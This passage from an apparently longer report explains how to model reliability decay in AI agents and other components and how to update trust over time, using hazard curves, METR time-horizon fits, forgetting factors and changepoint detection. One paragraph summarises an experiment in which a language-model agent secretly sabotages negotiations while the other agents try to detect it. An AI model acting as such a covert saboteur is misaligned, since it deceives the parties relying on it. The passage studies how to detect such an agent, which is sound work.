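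The dates of complaints can therefore be misleading. Anthropic says that none of the three changes was in force between 10 and 16 April for users with up-to-date software, but the BridgeBench claim and much of the press coverage date from that week. Individual subscribers may have waited longer for the higher default, because according to VentureBeat, the list of changes for 7 April mentions it only for business customers and those who connect through an API, the interface that other programs use to call the model.

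Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It had some reason to doubt them. In 2024, users had complained that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was getting worse, but The Decoder reported that the company found no widespread problem and had not changed the model. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, but he also describes a faulty software rollout in August 2025 that did make Opus 4.1 worse, for 56.5 hours.

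At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's everyday use reproduced the problems. The caching bug passed several human and automated code reviews and the automated tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

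A loss as small as the one from the length instruction is also hard to detect without a large test. If success falls from 80 to 77 per cent, a user who gives the tool 50 tasks a week will see one or two extra failures each week. A tester would need about 2,900 separate tasks for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Running the same tasks on both versions can reduce that number, but only if they include the kind of work that the tool now does worse.

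Claude Code had become worse, as its users had claimed, but in its post-mortem Anthropic attributed this to the software around the model, not to a weaker model. That doesn't explain all of benvanik's data, in which the number of files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of the three changes. The switch to letting the model decide how long to think fits those dates better, but a change in the user's work might also explain the drop. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who appreciated the post-mortem but still didn't trust Anthropic to have dealt with every problem.

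The API was not affected, so a delegator who had tested Claude through it would have seen steady scores while Claude Code got worse. She needs to run her fixed test set through the same product and settings she uses for real work, including an hour's idle time if her real sessions have it. If she also records the software version and effort setting with each result, she can look for a step in the scores at each release instead of fitting one slope to the whole record.

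## Which mathematical model fits which kind of decay?

A short record of falling scores often fits both a step model, which predicts that scores will stay at the lower level they reached with the latest release, and a slope model, which predicts that they will be lower still next month. A delegator therefore has to choose between the models partly from what she knows about the cause of the decline.

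### Choices to make before fitting a curve

The first step in choosing a model is to decide what unit to measure decay against. The Patriot's error grew with hours since the last restart, while an encryption key's risk grows with the number of messages. The unit also affects the shape of the curve. If each step of a session adds more text than the last, an agent could have a constant risk of error per word of context but a rising risk per step.

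In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to find out which of these two clocks suits language-model agents by keeping the number of operations the same and varying how much of the history the model could see. Success fell faster with task length when the software shortened the history, and Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline. But shortening the history also removed the agent's own earlier work. That loss may have outweighed any benefit from having less to read, so the result doesn't rule out harm from long contexts.

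The delegator then asks whether one failure ends the task. If it does, she models the time to the first failure. If the agent can get invoice 40 wrong and invoice 41 right, she models its reliability at each use. She also needs to know whether the cause of the decay acts gradually or suddenly, and whether anyone reset the component during the period her record covers, because if she keeps counting through a reset, she will model a fresh component as an old one.

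### When the first failure ends the task

The *hazard* at a step is the probability of a first failure there, given none so far. If the hazards are h₁, h₂ and so on, the probability of surviving n steps is

S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

With a constant hazard h, the probability of surviving n steps without failure is (1 − h)^n, or e^(−λt) in continuous time, where λ is the failure rate. This model suits faults that occur at random and leave no damage, such as a network connection that occasionally drops. Such a component doesn't age, and a long record without failures doesn't make its next step safer.

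The *Weibull* model lets the hazard change:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k), with hazard (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1).

In a Weibull model, the scale s is the time by which about 63 per cent of components have failed. The shape k determines whether the hazard falls over time (k below 1, as in a batch of machines where the defective ones break early) or rises (k above 1, as with wear). Theory gives the shape for an encryption key used with random 96-bit nonces. The chance that no nonce has repeated after Q messages is about e^(−Q²/2^97), a Weibull curve with k = 2 and s = 2^48.5.

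For most components, nobody can derive k, and a wrong guess can make a forecast very inaccurate. A component that survives 100 uses with probability 0.90 will survive 400 uses, four times as many, with probability 0.90^(4^k).

| Shape k | Hazard | Survives 50 uses | Survives 100 uses | Survives 400 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1 | Constant | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
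| 2 | Rises | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.19 |

If a delegator knows only that 90 out of 100 such components reached 100 uses, she can't tell which row applies. Knowing when the ten failures happened helps a little. On average, about seven of them would fall in the first fifty uses for k = 0.5, five for k = 1 and three for k = 2. But chance often moves these counts by one or two, so ten failures are usually enough to tell k = 0.5 from k = 2, but not to tell either from k = 1. A delegator with a single component that has never failed has no failure times to compare.

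### When each use succeeds or fails separately

Now let rₙ be the reliability at use n. Some components lose reliability quickly at first and then level off. *Geometric decline to a floor* describes this as

rₙ = f + (r₀ − f) × ρ^n,

where r₀ is the initial reliability, f is the floor, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining gap that survives each use. The volunteers in Mackworth's dial-watching experiment roughly fit this pattern, with a floor of about three-quarters. If the floor lies above the delegation threshold, this decay never gives the delegator a reason to stop. Unfortunately, the early part of the curve is nearly straight, so it contains little information about where the floor is.

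A *change point* model has one reliability up to some use c and another after it. It suits sudden changes, such as a supplier's update or a new tax rate. After such a change, results up to c are not direct evidence of the tool's reliability, however many there are.

Other components drift because of many small outside changes, some helpful and some harmful. A *random walk* can describe them. It works on the log-odds of success, xₙ = ln(rₙ/(1 − rₙ)), because log-odds can take any value while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1:

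xₙ = xₙ₋₁ + εₙ,

where each εₙ is a random step with mean zero and standard deviation σ. After n uses the standard deviation is σ√n. Suppose a fraud filter has a reliability of 0.95 today and σ is 0.05 per use. In 95 per cent of cases its reliability after 100 uses will lie between 0.88 and 0.98, and after 400 uses between 0.73 and 0.99. This model predicts no particular decline, but it does show how fast an old measurement loses its value.

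#### A hidden good or bad state

An agent may also switch between working well and being lost. In a *hidden-state* model, it moves from the good state to the bad one with probability u at each use and recovers with probability v. Nobody observes the state directly, only the errors. If the agent starts in the good state, the probability that it is in the bad one after n uses is

u/(u + v) × (1 − (1 − u − v)^n).

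Averaged over many runs, this model gives exactly the geometric decline to a floor, with ρ = 1 − u − v, so the average can be smooth even when every run changes suddenly.

The order of the errors can reveal switches between a good and a bad state. Suppose reliability is 0.98 in the good state and 0.50 in the bad one, and the chance per use of switching is u = 0.01 from good to bad and v = 0.04 from bad to good. In the long run the agent makes an error on about 12 per cent of uses, but the risk on the use right after an error is about 42 per cent. If reliability instead declined smoothly to the same long-run level in every run, and errors were independent, the long-run risk after an error would still be about 12 per cent.

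*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) collects evidence of such clustering. Edits by SWE-agent, a programming agent, running on GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent after a failed edit. Harder tasks could explain that gap. However, in a comparison on another benchmark, Toolathlon, that held the model and task fixed, a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual sequence of tool calls if the previous call had done so. The paper also presents an illustrative three-state model in which long-run survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error and recovers.

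If logs record what the agent was doing at each step, a delegator can use them to define the model's states. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) fit a chain of intermediate states that ends in success or failure. They test whether the chain matches the logs before using it to forecast how reliable the agent would be if allowed more steps.

### When a reset restores only part

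Engineers describe a complete repair as "good as new" and a repair that leaves the hazard unchanged as "bad as old". Masaaki Kijima's 1989 model covers the range between by giving a component a *virtual age*. After a repair, the component behaves like one of age V, so its chance of surviving x more uses is S(V + x)/S(V).

Let Xₙ be the number of uses between one reset and the next, and let q be the share of ageing that a reset leaves behind. Kijima proposed two rules:

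- Vₙ = Vₙ₋₁ + q × Xₙ, where a reset removes only damage done since the previous reset;
- Vₙ = q × (Vₙ₋₁ + Xₙ), where it removes a share of all the damage so far.

Under both, q = 0 means good as new and q = 1 means bad as old. An agent with memory roughly follows the first rule if each new session clears the context but keeps any errors the agent has saved. A clean-up that removes a fixed share of all bad notes, old and new, follows the second rule.

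The component with shape 2 has a 0.19 probability of surviving 400 uses without resets. Complete resets every 100 uses raise that to 0.66. If each reset removes only half the ageing, the probability is 0.35 under the first rule, because virtual age after successive resets rises to 50, 100 and 150. Under the second rule it is 0.42, because virtual age never exceeds 100 after a reset. With shape 0.5, complete resets would lower survival from 0.81 to 0.66, since each one returns the component to its riskiest period.

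| Model | Formula | Suitable case |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | S(t) = e^(−λt) | Random faults that leave no damage, such as dropped connections |
| Weibull hazard | S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k) | Early failures from hidden defects (k < 1); wear or a shrinking safety margin (k > 1) |
| Geometric decline to a floor | rₙ = f + (r₀ − f) × ρ^n | Quick early loss that levels off, as in a long watch |
| Change point | r = a up to use c, then r = b | A supplier's update or a new tax rate |
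| Random walk on log-odds | xₙ = xₙ₋₁ + εₙ | Many small changes in the world or in opponents' methods |
| Hidden good/bad state | Turns bad with probability u, recovers with probability v | An agent that loses track and sometimes recovers |
| Virtual age | Vₙ = Vₙ₋₁ + qXₙ, or Vₙ = q(Vₙ₋₁ + Xₙ) | A restart that clears the context but not the memory |

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Researchers have disagreed about which hazard describes AI agents. Most of their evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that gives agents software tasks and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. An agent's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. Time in these hazard models is therefore measured in minutes of human work. METR (2026) warned in January that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently.

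METR fits each agent's success rate with the curve

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a simpler curve fits about as well. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, its horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them ruins the whole.

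A constant hazard implies that the 80 per cent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5). METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord thought close enough given the noise. Human results fit less well. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6 per cent success at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20 per cent.

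Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with Weibull curves. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. On this reading, an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail, and this effect is stronger for people. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepted the result and abandoned the constant-hazard model.

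Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven, so it remained unclear which curve to use. In March, METR (2026) compared a wider range of curves by testing how well each predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A version of METR's curve with the same slope for every model did best, but the Weibull and several others came close.

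The choice of model matters most at the high success rates that many delegators need. Ord calculates that the 99 per cent horizon is twenty times shorter under the Weibull than under METR's curve. For an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours, a constant hazard gives a 99 per cent horizon of about nine minutes, while a Weibull with shape 0.6 gives about half a minute. The data at such high success rates are too sparse to tell which figure is right.

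### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

All these fits pool tasks of different difficulty. Hard tasks tend to fail early, as in the document-editing test, so the pooled hazard can decline even if each task's own risk stays the same. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a constant 1 per cent risk of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a constant 10 per cent risk.

| Steps completed | Share of hard tasks among survivors | Pooled risk at the next step |
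|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 13% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 1% | 1.1% |

The pooled risk falls by four-fifths, and the effect is general. If each task has its own constant rate λ, the pooled hazard at time t is the average rate among the tasks still running:

h(t) = E[λe^(−λt)] ÷ E[e^(−λt)].

Differentiating this gives h′(t) = −Var(λ), where the variance is again taken over the survivors. A variance can't be negative, so the pooled hazard falls unless all the surviving tasks have the same rate.

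A mixture can reproduce METR's curve even if the risk stays constant during each task. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the average of e^(−λt) is 1/(1 + t/h), which is METR's formula with β = 1. The 80 per cent horizon is then a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, which fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 15 and 59 minutes better than a single half-life does.

Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) shows in a single-author preprint, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that any METR curve with β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. Similarly, a pooled Weibull fit with shape κ could come from tasks with any Weibull shape of κ or higher. When Zhao simulated varied tasks with constant hazards, the pooled fit had a shape of 0.53. Hamilton's values of 0.6 to 0.9 are therefore compatible with agents whose risk falls,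 stays constant or rises as they work. The lower value for people is ambiguous for the same reason, and Ord points out that it also pools people of different ability.

METR's tasks seem to vary a great deal. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimate that difficulty for AI systems hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. According to Zhao, they also found that an agent's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the attempts were independent. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that ignoring this variation makes METR's 80 per cent horizons about ten times too long.

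### Telling real change from a mixture

Repeated attempts at each task can separate the two explanations under some assumptions, but single attempts can't, however many tasks there are. If a task has a constant failure rate λ, two independent runs of length t both succeed with probability e^(−λt) × e^(−λt), which is also the probability that one run of length 2t succeeds. This equality holds for every λ, so it also holds on average across tasks with different failure rates, provided the mixture of rates is the same at every length. If each task instead has a Weibull hazard with shape k, the probability that two runs of length t both succeed equals the probability that one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds. That length is less than 2t if the hazard rises over time (k > 1) and more than 2t if it falls (k < 1).

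Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data, pairing runs from different batches in case runs launched together shared faults. For GPT-5 in the first release, the matching length was about 1.23t, which implies a shape of about 3.3. The 95 per cent intervals lay entirely in the range for a rising hazard for all five leading models in that release, and for three of the five that Zhao could test this way in the second. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times and compared all pairs of runs, none of the second release's ten leading models had such an interval. No model in the main analyses showed a clearly falling hazard.

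These results are weak evidence that agents get worse during a task. If every task were either within an agent's ability or beyond it, two runs of the same task would always agree, and the test would show an extremely steep rise in hazard even though nothing changed during the run. The test also treats a one-hour task as equivalent to the first hour of a two-hour task, which METR's data can't confirm. In the benchmark used by Khanal and colleagues, average success rose slightly, from 50.5 per cent on long tasks to 52.1 per cent on very long ones. An agent can't be more likely to finish a whole task than its first half, so unless the rise was due to chance, the longest tasks must have been easier in some other way.

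Step-by-step logs are more direct evidence. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model that doesn't assume any particular shape:

ln(hₜ/(1 − hₜ)) = αₜ + Xβ.

Each step has its own term αₜ, and X holds recorded features such as the model and the test condition. A run that reaches the last step without the event still counts as a survivor for every step it completed. The event in that paper was an agent's decision to end the episode, but a delegator can use the same formula for first errors. The formula corrects only for recorded differences, so if task difficulty isn't recorded, hard tasks will still drop out early and make later steps look safer.

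Hidden differences in difficulty can make constant hazards look as if they fall, but never as if they rise. A rising pooled hazard therefore means that later steps really are riskier for at least some tasks, because the agent gets worse or because the steps get harder. Repetitive work reduces the second possibility. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave models tasks such as replacing letters in a string by a fixed rule. The probability of getting a whole sequence of length N right fell faster than a constant error rate allows, and followed

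exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1)),

where β₀ is the basic error rate and α is the factor by which errors accumulate. With illustrative values of β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.02, a model gets 99 per cent of ten-item sequences right, 49 per cent of hundred-item ones and almost none of length 200. With α = 1, it would still get 82 per cent of the longest ones right. But the formula compares sequences of different lengths, so it doesn't show whether errors become more frequent towards the end of a sequence or whether a longer sequence is harder from its first item.

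Mittal's study shows how easy it is to misread step data. Across nine models and 10,664 runs, a constant error rate fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal tested only two alternatives, a straight line and a sudden threshold, so a Weibull might have fit better. Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But that average includes steps after the first error, and the agents rarely recovered from one. Accuracy would therefore fall even with a constant hazard, because more and more runs would already have failed.

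Mittal projects a success rate of 0.42 over eight steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61^8 is only about 0.02. Averaging many curves, some of them nearly perfect, could give a figure like 0.42. The forecast would then describe a mixture of easy and hard cases, and a delegator couldn't apply it to any one agent.

She can avoid most of these difficulties by running the same task many times and applying the earlier log comparison, which counts only runs still free of error. The result affects whether she should restart an agent halfway through a long job. If the agent's hazard really falls as it works, a restart brings back the risky early steps. If the pooled hazard falls only because tasks differ, restarting the agent on the same task leaves its risk unchanged. If the hazard rises because of what has built up in the session, a restart should lower it.

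## How should a delegator update trust when the past no longer predicts the present?

Laplace's rule gives every past outcome the same weight. A delegator who suspects decay wants to favour outcomes that reflect the component as it is now, but if she discards too much of the record, her estimate will depend mostly on chance. She can gradually reduce the weight of older results, ignore results beyond a fixed age, or estimate when the component changed.

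### Letting old results fade

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed a rating method for online traders, whose behaviour may change over time. It keeps a running total R of good outcomes and S of bad ones. Each time an outcome arrives, the delegator takes three steps:

1. Multiply both totals by a *forgetting factor* g, a number between 0 and 1.
2. Add 1 to R if the outcome was good, or to S if it was bad.
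3. Estimate reliability as (R + 1)/(R + S + 2).

With g = 1 nothing fades, and the estimate is the same as Laplace's. With g = 0 only the latest outcome counts. In between, an outcome that is k steps old has weight g^k, and the weights in a long record add up to

1 + g + g² + … = **1/(1 − g)**.

A factor of 0.98 therefore keeps about 50 outcomes' worth of evidence in memory, and a factor of 0.9 keeps about ten.

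*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) works through a case with a decay factor of g = 0.5. After five successes, Laplace's rule predicts another with probability 0.86 and the fading rule with probability 0.75. If the sixth outcome is a failure, Laplace's figure falls to 0.75 and the fading rule's to just under 0.50. The fading rule reacts quickly because it discounts older outcomes, so a new one never has much past evidence to outweigh.

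This also caps the estimate at (m + 1)/(m + 2), where m = 1/(1 − g), even after an endless run of successes. If the delegation threshold is 0.90, no component can ever pass it when g is 0.875 or less. Setting g to 0.9 raises the cap to 0.92, but a component whose true reliability is 0.98 would still get an average estimate of only 0.90, so the delegator would reject it much of the time.

In the invoice example, the agent got 147 of the first 150 invoices right and 40 of the last 50. Pooling all 200 gives an estimate of 0.935. With a factor of 0.98, and with the errors spread evenly within each phase, the last 50 invoices have a total weight of 31.8 and the first 150 have 17.3. Ignoring the prior, the estimate is then (31.8 × 0.80 + 17.3 × 0.98)/49.1, or about 0.86. This is below the threshold of 0.90, so the delegator would stop using the agent, although about a third of the weight still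 comes from the period when it worked well.

### Noise and delay

With a shorter memory, a delegator detects a change sooner but also reacts more to chance. The table assumes a long record at a steady reliability of 0.98, followed by a sudden drop to 0.80. It ignores the prior.

| Factor g | Evidence in memory (outcomes) | Chance variation before the drop (standard deviation) | Outcomes after the drop until the average estimate is below 0.90 |
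|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.032 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.022 | 12 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.014 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.010 | 59 |

A delegator who pooled all her results would need more than 120 further invoices after the first 150 before her estimate fell below 0.90.

ElSalamouny and colleagues found little guidance on choosing the factor. One suggestion they quote is g = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of outcomes over which the delegator believes reliability stays constant, but it comes with no method for estimating m. If she has a model of the drift, she can do better. For a component whose log-odds of success follow a slow random walk with step size σ, the theory of tracking a moving quantity through noise gives a best factor of about

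g = 1 − σ√(r(1 − r)).

The fraud filter described earlier had a reliability r of 0.95 and a σ of 0.05, which gives a factor of about 0.989, or a memory of roughly 90 outcomes.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) compared several forgetting factors on data from language-model agents. Five agents negotiated over 20 successive projects, and one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. After each negotiation, each honest agent counted every other agent's cooperative and obstructive acts, and a program updated its trust in them with Jøsang and Ismail's rule. An honest agent detected the saboteur if it trusted the saboteur less than every other honest agent. Averaged over all models and conditions, the detection rate was 86.5 per cent with a factor of 0.5, 89.8 per cent with 0.7, 91.0 per cent with 0.9 and 89.8 per cent with no forgetting.

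The gain of 1.2 points from forgetting is weak support for a forgetting factor of 0.9. All the negotiations used that factor, and Sarker and colleagues recalculated the trust scores for other factors afterwards, so the comparison can't show how agents with different scores would have negotiated. The saboteur also kept the same role throughout, so the test didn't include a party changing its behaviour, which is the situation forgetting is meant for.

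Better estimates also didn't automatically lead to better decisions, as trust scores alone didn't significantly raise the rate of agreement. But in one of the two settings, agents running on Grok-4.1-Fast reached agreement 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points more often with the same scores once their instructions explained how to use them. A delegator likewise needs to decide in advance what she will do when an estimate crosses her threshold.

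### Keeping only recent results

A *sliding window* counts the last w outcomes equally and ignores the rest. For the invoice agent, a window of fifty gives the estimate of 0.79 calculated earlier.

The window removes old evidence completely, which a forgetting factor never does, but the factor can respond faster to a change. A factor of 0.98 gives an estimate about as steady as a plain average of 99 outcomes, because the small weights on many older results still help to average out chance. After the drop in reliability from 0.98 to 0.80, the factor's estimate takes 30 outcomes to fall below 0.90, while the estimate from a window of 99 takes about 45. The factor is quicker at first because it gives the newest results the most weight. By the 99th outcome after the drop, the window contains only new results, while 14 per cent of the factor's weight is still on old ones.

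A window can also make the success rate jump because an old result drops out. In a window of fifty, a new success raises the rate by two percentage points if it replaces an error and leaves it unchanged if it replaces another success.

The delegator has to choose the window's length before she looks at the results. If she tries several lengths and keeps the one with the most striking success rate, she is searching for a change point and needs to account for that search when she interprets the rate.

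### Estimating when the change happened

Ryan Adams and David MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) treats the time since the last change as unknown. The delegator considers every possible *run length*, meaning the number of outcomes since reliability last changed. For each one she keeps a probability and the counts of successes and failures within that run. When an outcome arrives, she updates them as follows:

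1. For each run, calculate how probable the outcome was given that run's counts, for example by Laplace's rule.
2. Multiply the run's probability by that figure.
3. Assign a share 1 − H of the result to a run that is one outcome longer and a share H to a new run of length zero, where H is the assumed chance of a change at each use.
4. Add the outcome to the counts of the runs that continue, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

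Her forecast is the average of the runs' estimates, weighted by their probabilities. When results are stable, long runs have most of the probability, so she uses most of the record. After a clear change, the probability moves to short runs and the old results lose their influence.

Suppose the agent has got 147 of 150 invoices right and there is a 1 in 200 chance that the next invoice starts a new run. For simplicity, this example considers only whether the old run continues or a new one starts at that invoice. The probability of an error is 4/152, or 0.026, if the old run continues and 0.5 if a new one starts. An error therefore multiplies the odds of a new run by 19, raising its probability from 0.5 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the next answer is also wrong, the probability rises to 66 per cent. If it is correct instead, the probability falls to 3 per cent.

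*A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (Liu, 2018) describes a general scheme that covers this method and several others. Before each outcome, the delegator predicts how reliability may have changed since the last one, then updates that prediction with the new result. This gives the ordinary Beta rule if she assumes that reliability never changes, and the change-point method if she assumes that it usually stays constant but occasionally jumps to a new value.

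The assumption matters most for a component that switches back and forth. For the last section's agent, which alternates between a good and a bad state, one error should lower the forecast from its long-run 88 per cent to about 58 per cent, but a forgetting factor of 0.98 would lower it by less than two points. ElSalamouny and colleagues derived a formula for the error that the fading rule makes on components with hidden states, and found that the error depends heavily on how stable those states are.

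#### How strong is the evidence in the invoice record?

Suppose the supplier announced an update after invoice 150, so the delegator had a reason to test that point before she saw any results. She compares two hypotheses. Under the first, one unknown reliability produced all 200 outcomes. Under the second, one reliability produced the first 150 and another, unrelated to it, produced the last 50. With uniform priors, the probability of a particular sequence with s successes and f failures is s! f!/(s + f + 1)!, so the ratio of the two probabilities, called the *Bayes factor*, is

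(147! 3!/151!) × (40! 10!/51!) ÷ (187! 13!/201!) ≈ **407**.

The record is about 400 times more probable if reliability changed at that point than if it never changed. A delegator who began with even odds would end up more than 99 per cent sure of a change.

If she had no reason to single out invoice 150, a change could have followed any of the first 199 invoices. She then has to spread the prior probability of a change over all those positions, most of which fit the record poorly. The Bayes factor for "a change somewhere" is the average of the Bayes factors for each position, not the highest of them.

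The average depends on where the errors fell. Suppose they came on invoices 25, 75 and 125, and then on every fifth invoice from 153 to 198. The best split, after invoice 152, has a Bayes factor of about 630, but the average over all 199 positions is only about 25. A delegator who began with even odds would still be about 96 per cent sure of a change. If she reported 630 instead of 25, she would overstate her evidence 25-fold.

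She would be more confident that a change happened than about when it happened. If there was a single change, there is about a three-in-four chance that it came between invoices 140 and 157. Her forecast for the next invoice, averaged over all the possibilities, is about 0.8. In this case, her decision to stop using the agent doesn't depend on knowing exactly when the change happened.

### When no results arrive

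Jøsang and Ismail's rule applies its forgetting factor only when a new outcome arrives. If the invoice agent sits idle for six months, the delegator's estimate of its reliability will be as high as it was on the last day of work, and the delegator will be just as confident in it. But tax rates and suppliers' software change even while the agent is idle. When reliability decays with time like this, the delegator should apply the forgetting factor every day, with or without a new outcome. Sarker and colleagues similarly applied theirs after every negotiation, even when an agent had nothing new to report about another party. Waiting for a new outcome may be right for an encryption key, which loses its safety margin only through use.

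As the totals R and S shrink, the estimate returns to the prior and becomes more uncertain. *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (Müller, Meuser and colleagues, 2019) recommends this for road vehicles that share sensor readings, arguing that trust "should fade into uncertainty over time" because a sensor that worked well long ago may have degraded since.

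*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) makes trust fade to zero instead. It scores *agent skills*, add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities, between 0 and 1 on their author's identity, an analysis of their code, their popularity and their security history. It then multiplies each score by e^(−0.01t), where t is the number of days since the skill's last update, so the score halves about every 69 days without an update.

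The next table applies both kinds of fading, at the same rate, to the invoice agent's full record. In the middle columns only the evidence fades, and in the last column the estimate itself fades.

| Days without a result | Evidence left (outcomes) | Estimate fading to the prior | Its standard deviation | Estimate fading to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 69 | 100 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
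| 180 | 33 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 365 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

An estimate of 0.02 would mean that the agent gets almost every invoice wrong. If the delegator believed that, she could profit by doing the opposite of whatever it recommended. A year of silence can't justify such a belief. It should make her less sure whether the agent is good or bad.

Bhardwaj's score doesn't have to meet this standard because it is not a probability of success. A low score can work as a policy of not running neglected software, which is plausibly justified because unmaintained skills can accumulate unfixed vulnerabilities. But the single number doesn't distinguish old evidence from bad evidence. Under the proposal's categories, a signed skill with a perfect score would count as "unsigned" after 139 days without an update, even though its signature hadn't changed.

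At each update, the proposal also recalculates the score from current information and then restarts the clock. For a delegator who relies on past results, an update has the opposite effect, because that is when those results are least certain to apply.

#### How fast should confidence fall?

Müller and colleagues use a different formula from the daily forgetting factor. They divide an opinion about a source into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. The forecast is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, set by the *base rate*, their term for the prior estimate. To age the opinion, they multiply belief and disbelief by p, the probability that the old trust is still valid, and add what is left over to uncertainty. A little algebra turns this into

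new forecast = p × old forecast + (1 − p) × base rate.

With p = 0.5 and a base rate of 0.5, Müller and colleagues' formula lowers the invoice agent's forecast from 0.93 to 0.72, while halving the totals R and S leaves it at 0.93. The results differ because the formulas describe different risks. Halving the totals suits slow drift, after which the old record is still roughly right. Müller and colleagues' formula suits cases where the component may have been replaced or broken without the delegator knowing, which could make the old record useless to her.

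In either case she has to choose the prior carefully, since that is where the forecast ends up. A uniform prior takes it to 0.5, which is too low if most agents of this type get 90 per cent of invoices right. The prior can also be too generous, because the forecast for an agent with a bad record rises back towards it while the agent is idle, and a dishonest agent could exploit this.

The wider uncertainty doesn't affect the decision to delegate a single invoice, because the expected gain depends only on the average estimate. It does matter when the delegator is deciding whether to pay for a check, because a check is worth more when she is less certain.

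### After an update or a restart

When the supplier announces an update, the delegator knows when a change may have happened but not whether it affects her work. She would lose good evidence by discarding the whole record if the update was trivial, but she could miss a serious fault by keeping all of it.

The delegator can weigh two hypotheses, that the update changed the agent's reliability and that it didn't. Suppose the agent got 147 of 150 invoices right before the update, and she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its reliability is unchanged. If it is unchanged, she estimates it at 0.97. If it has changed, she starts again from a uniform prior, which gives an estimate of 0.5. Her forecast is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.88, just below her threshold. If she expected even a changed agent to get about 90 per cent right, her forecast would be 0.96, and she could continue.

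New results then determine how much weight the old record keeps. If the update changed the agent's reliability, the delegator would have to start again from the uniform prior. If the updated agent gets ten out of ten right, the probability that nothing changed rises to 97 per cent and her forecast returns to 0.97. If it gets only eight right, the probability falls to 56 per cent and the forecast is 0.87. A simpler rule would keep a fixed fraction of the old totals, such as one-fifth, or 30 outcomes. The same eight out of ten would then give 0.91, which is above the threshold, because the retained outcomes keep their weight even when the new results contradict them.

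The 80 per cent is a judgement, which the delegator can base on what the supplier changed. The bug that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so past results from sessions without such a break would still have been good evidence about similar sessions. A change to the instructions for every session would have put the whole record in doubt. The delegator can also run the new version on her fixed set of old invoices and raise the probability if it does as well as before.

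A restart requires different treatment because it can make old evidence relevant again. If an agent gets worse as a session grows long, its results from the start of earlier sessions best predict how it will begin the next one. Its latest results, from the end of the last session, are the least useful for this, yet a forgetting factor applied to the whole sequence would give them the most weight. The delegator should instead compare outcomes at the same point after each restart, and give older sessions less weight only if the agent also changes over the longer term.

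### When nobody knows the right answer

All the rules so far require knowing whether each result was right. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call this *outcome-based* updating. Often the right answer isn't available, and people judge a source by whether it agrees with what they already think. The paper calls this *belief-based* updating and examines an influential model of it by the philosopher Erik Olsson.

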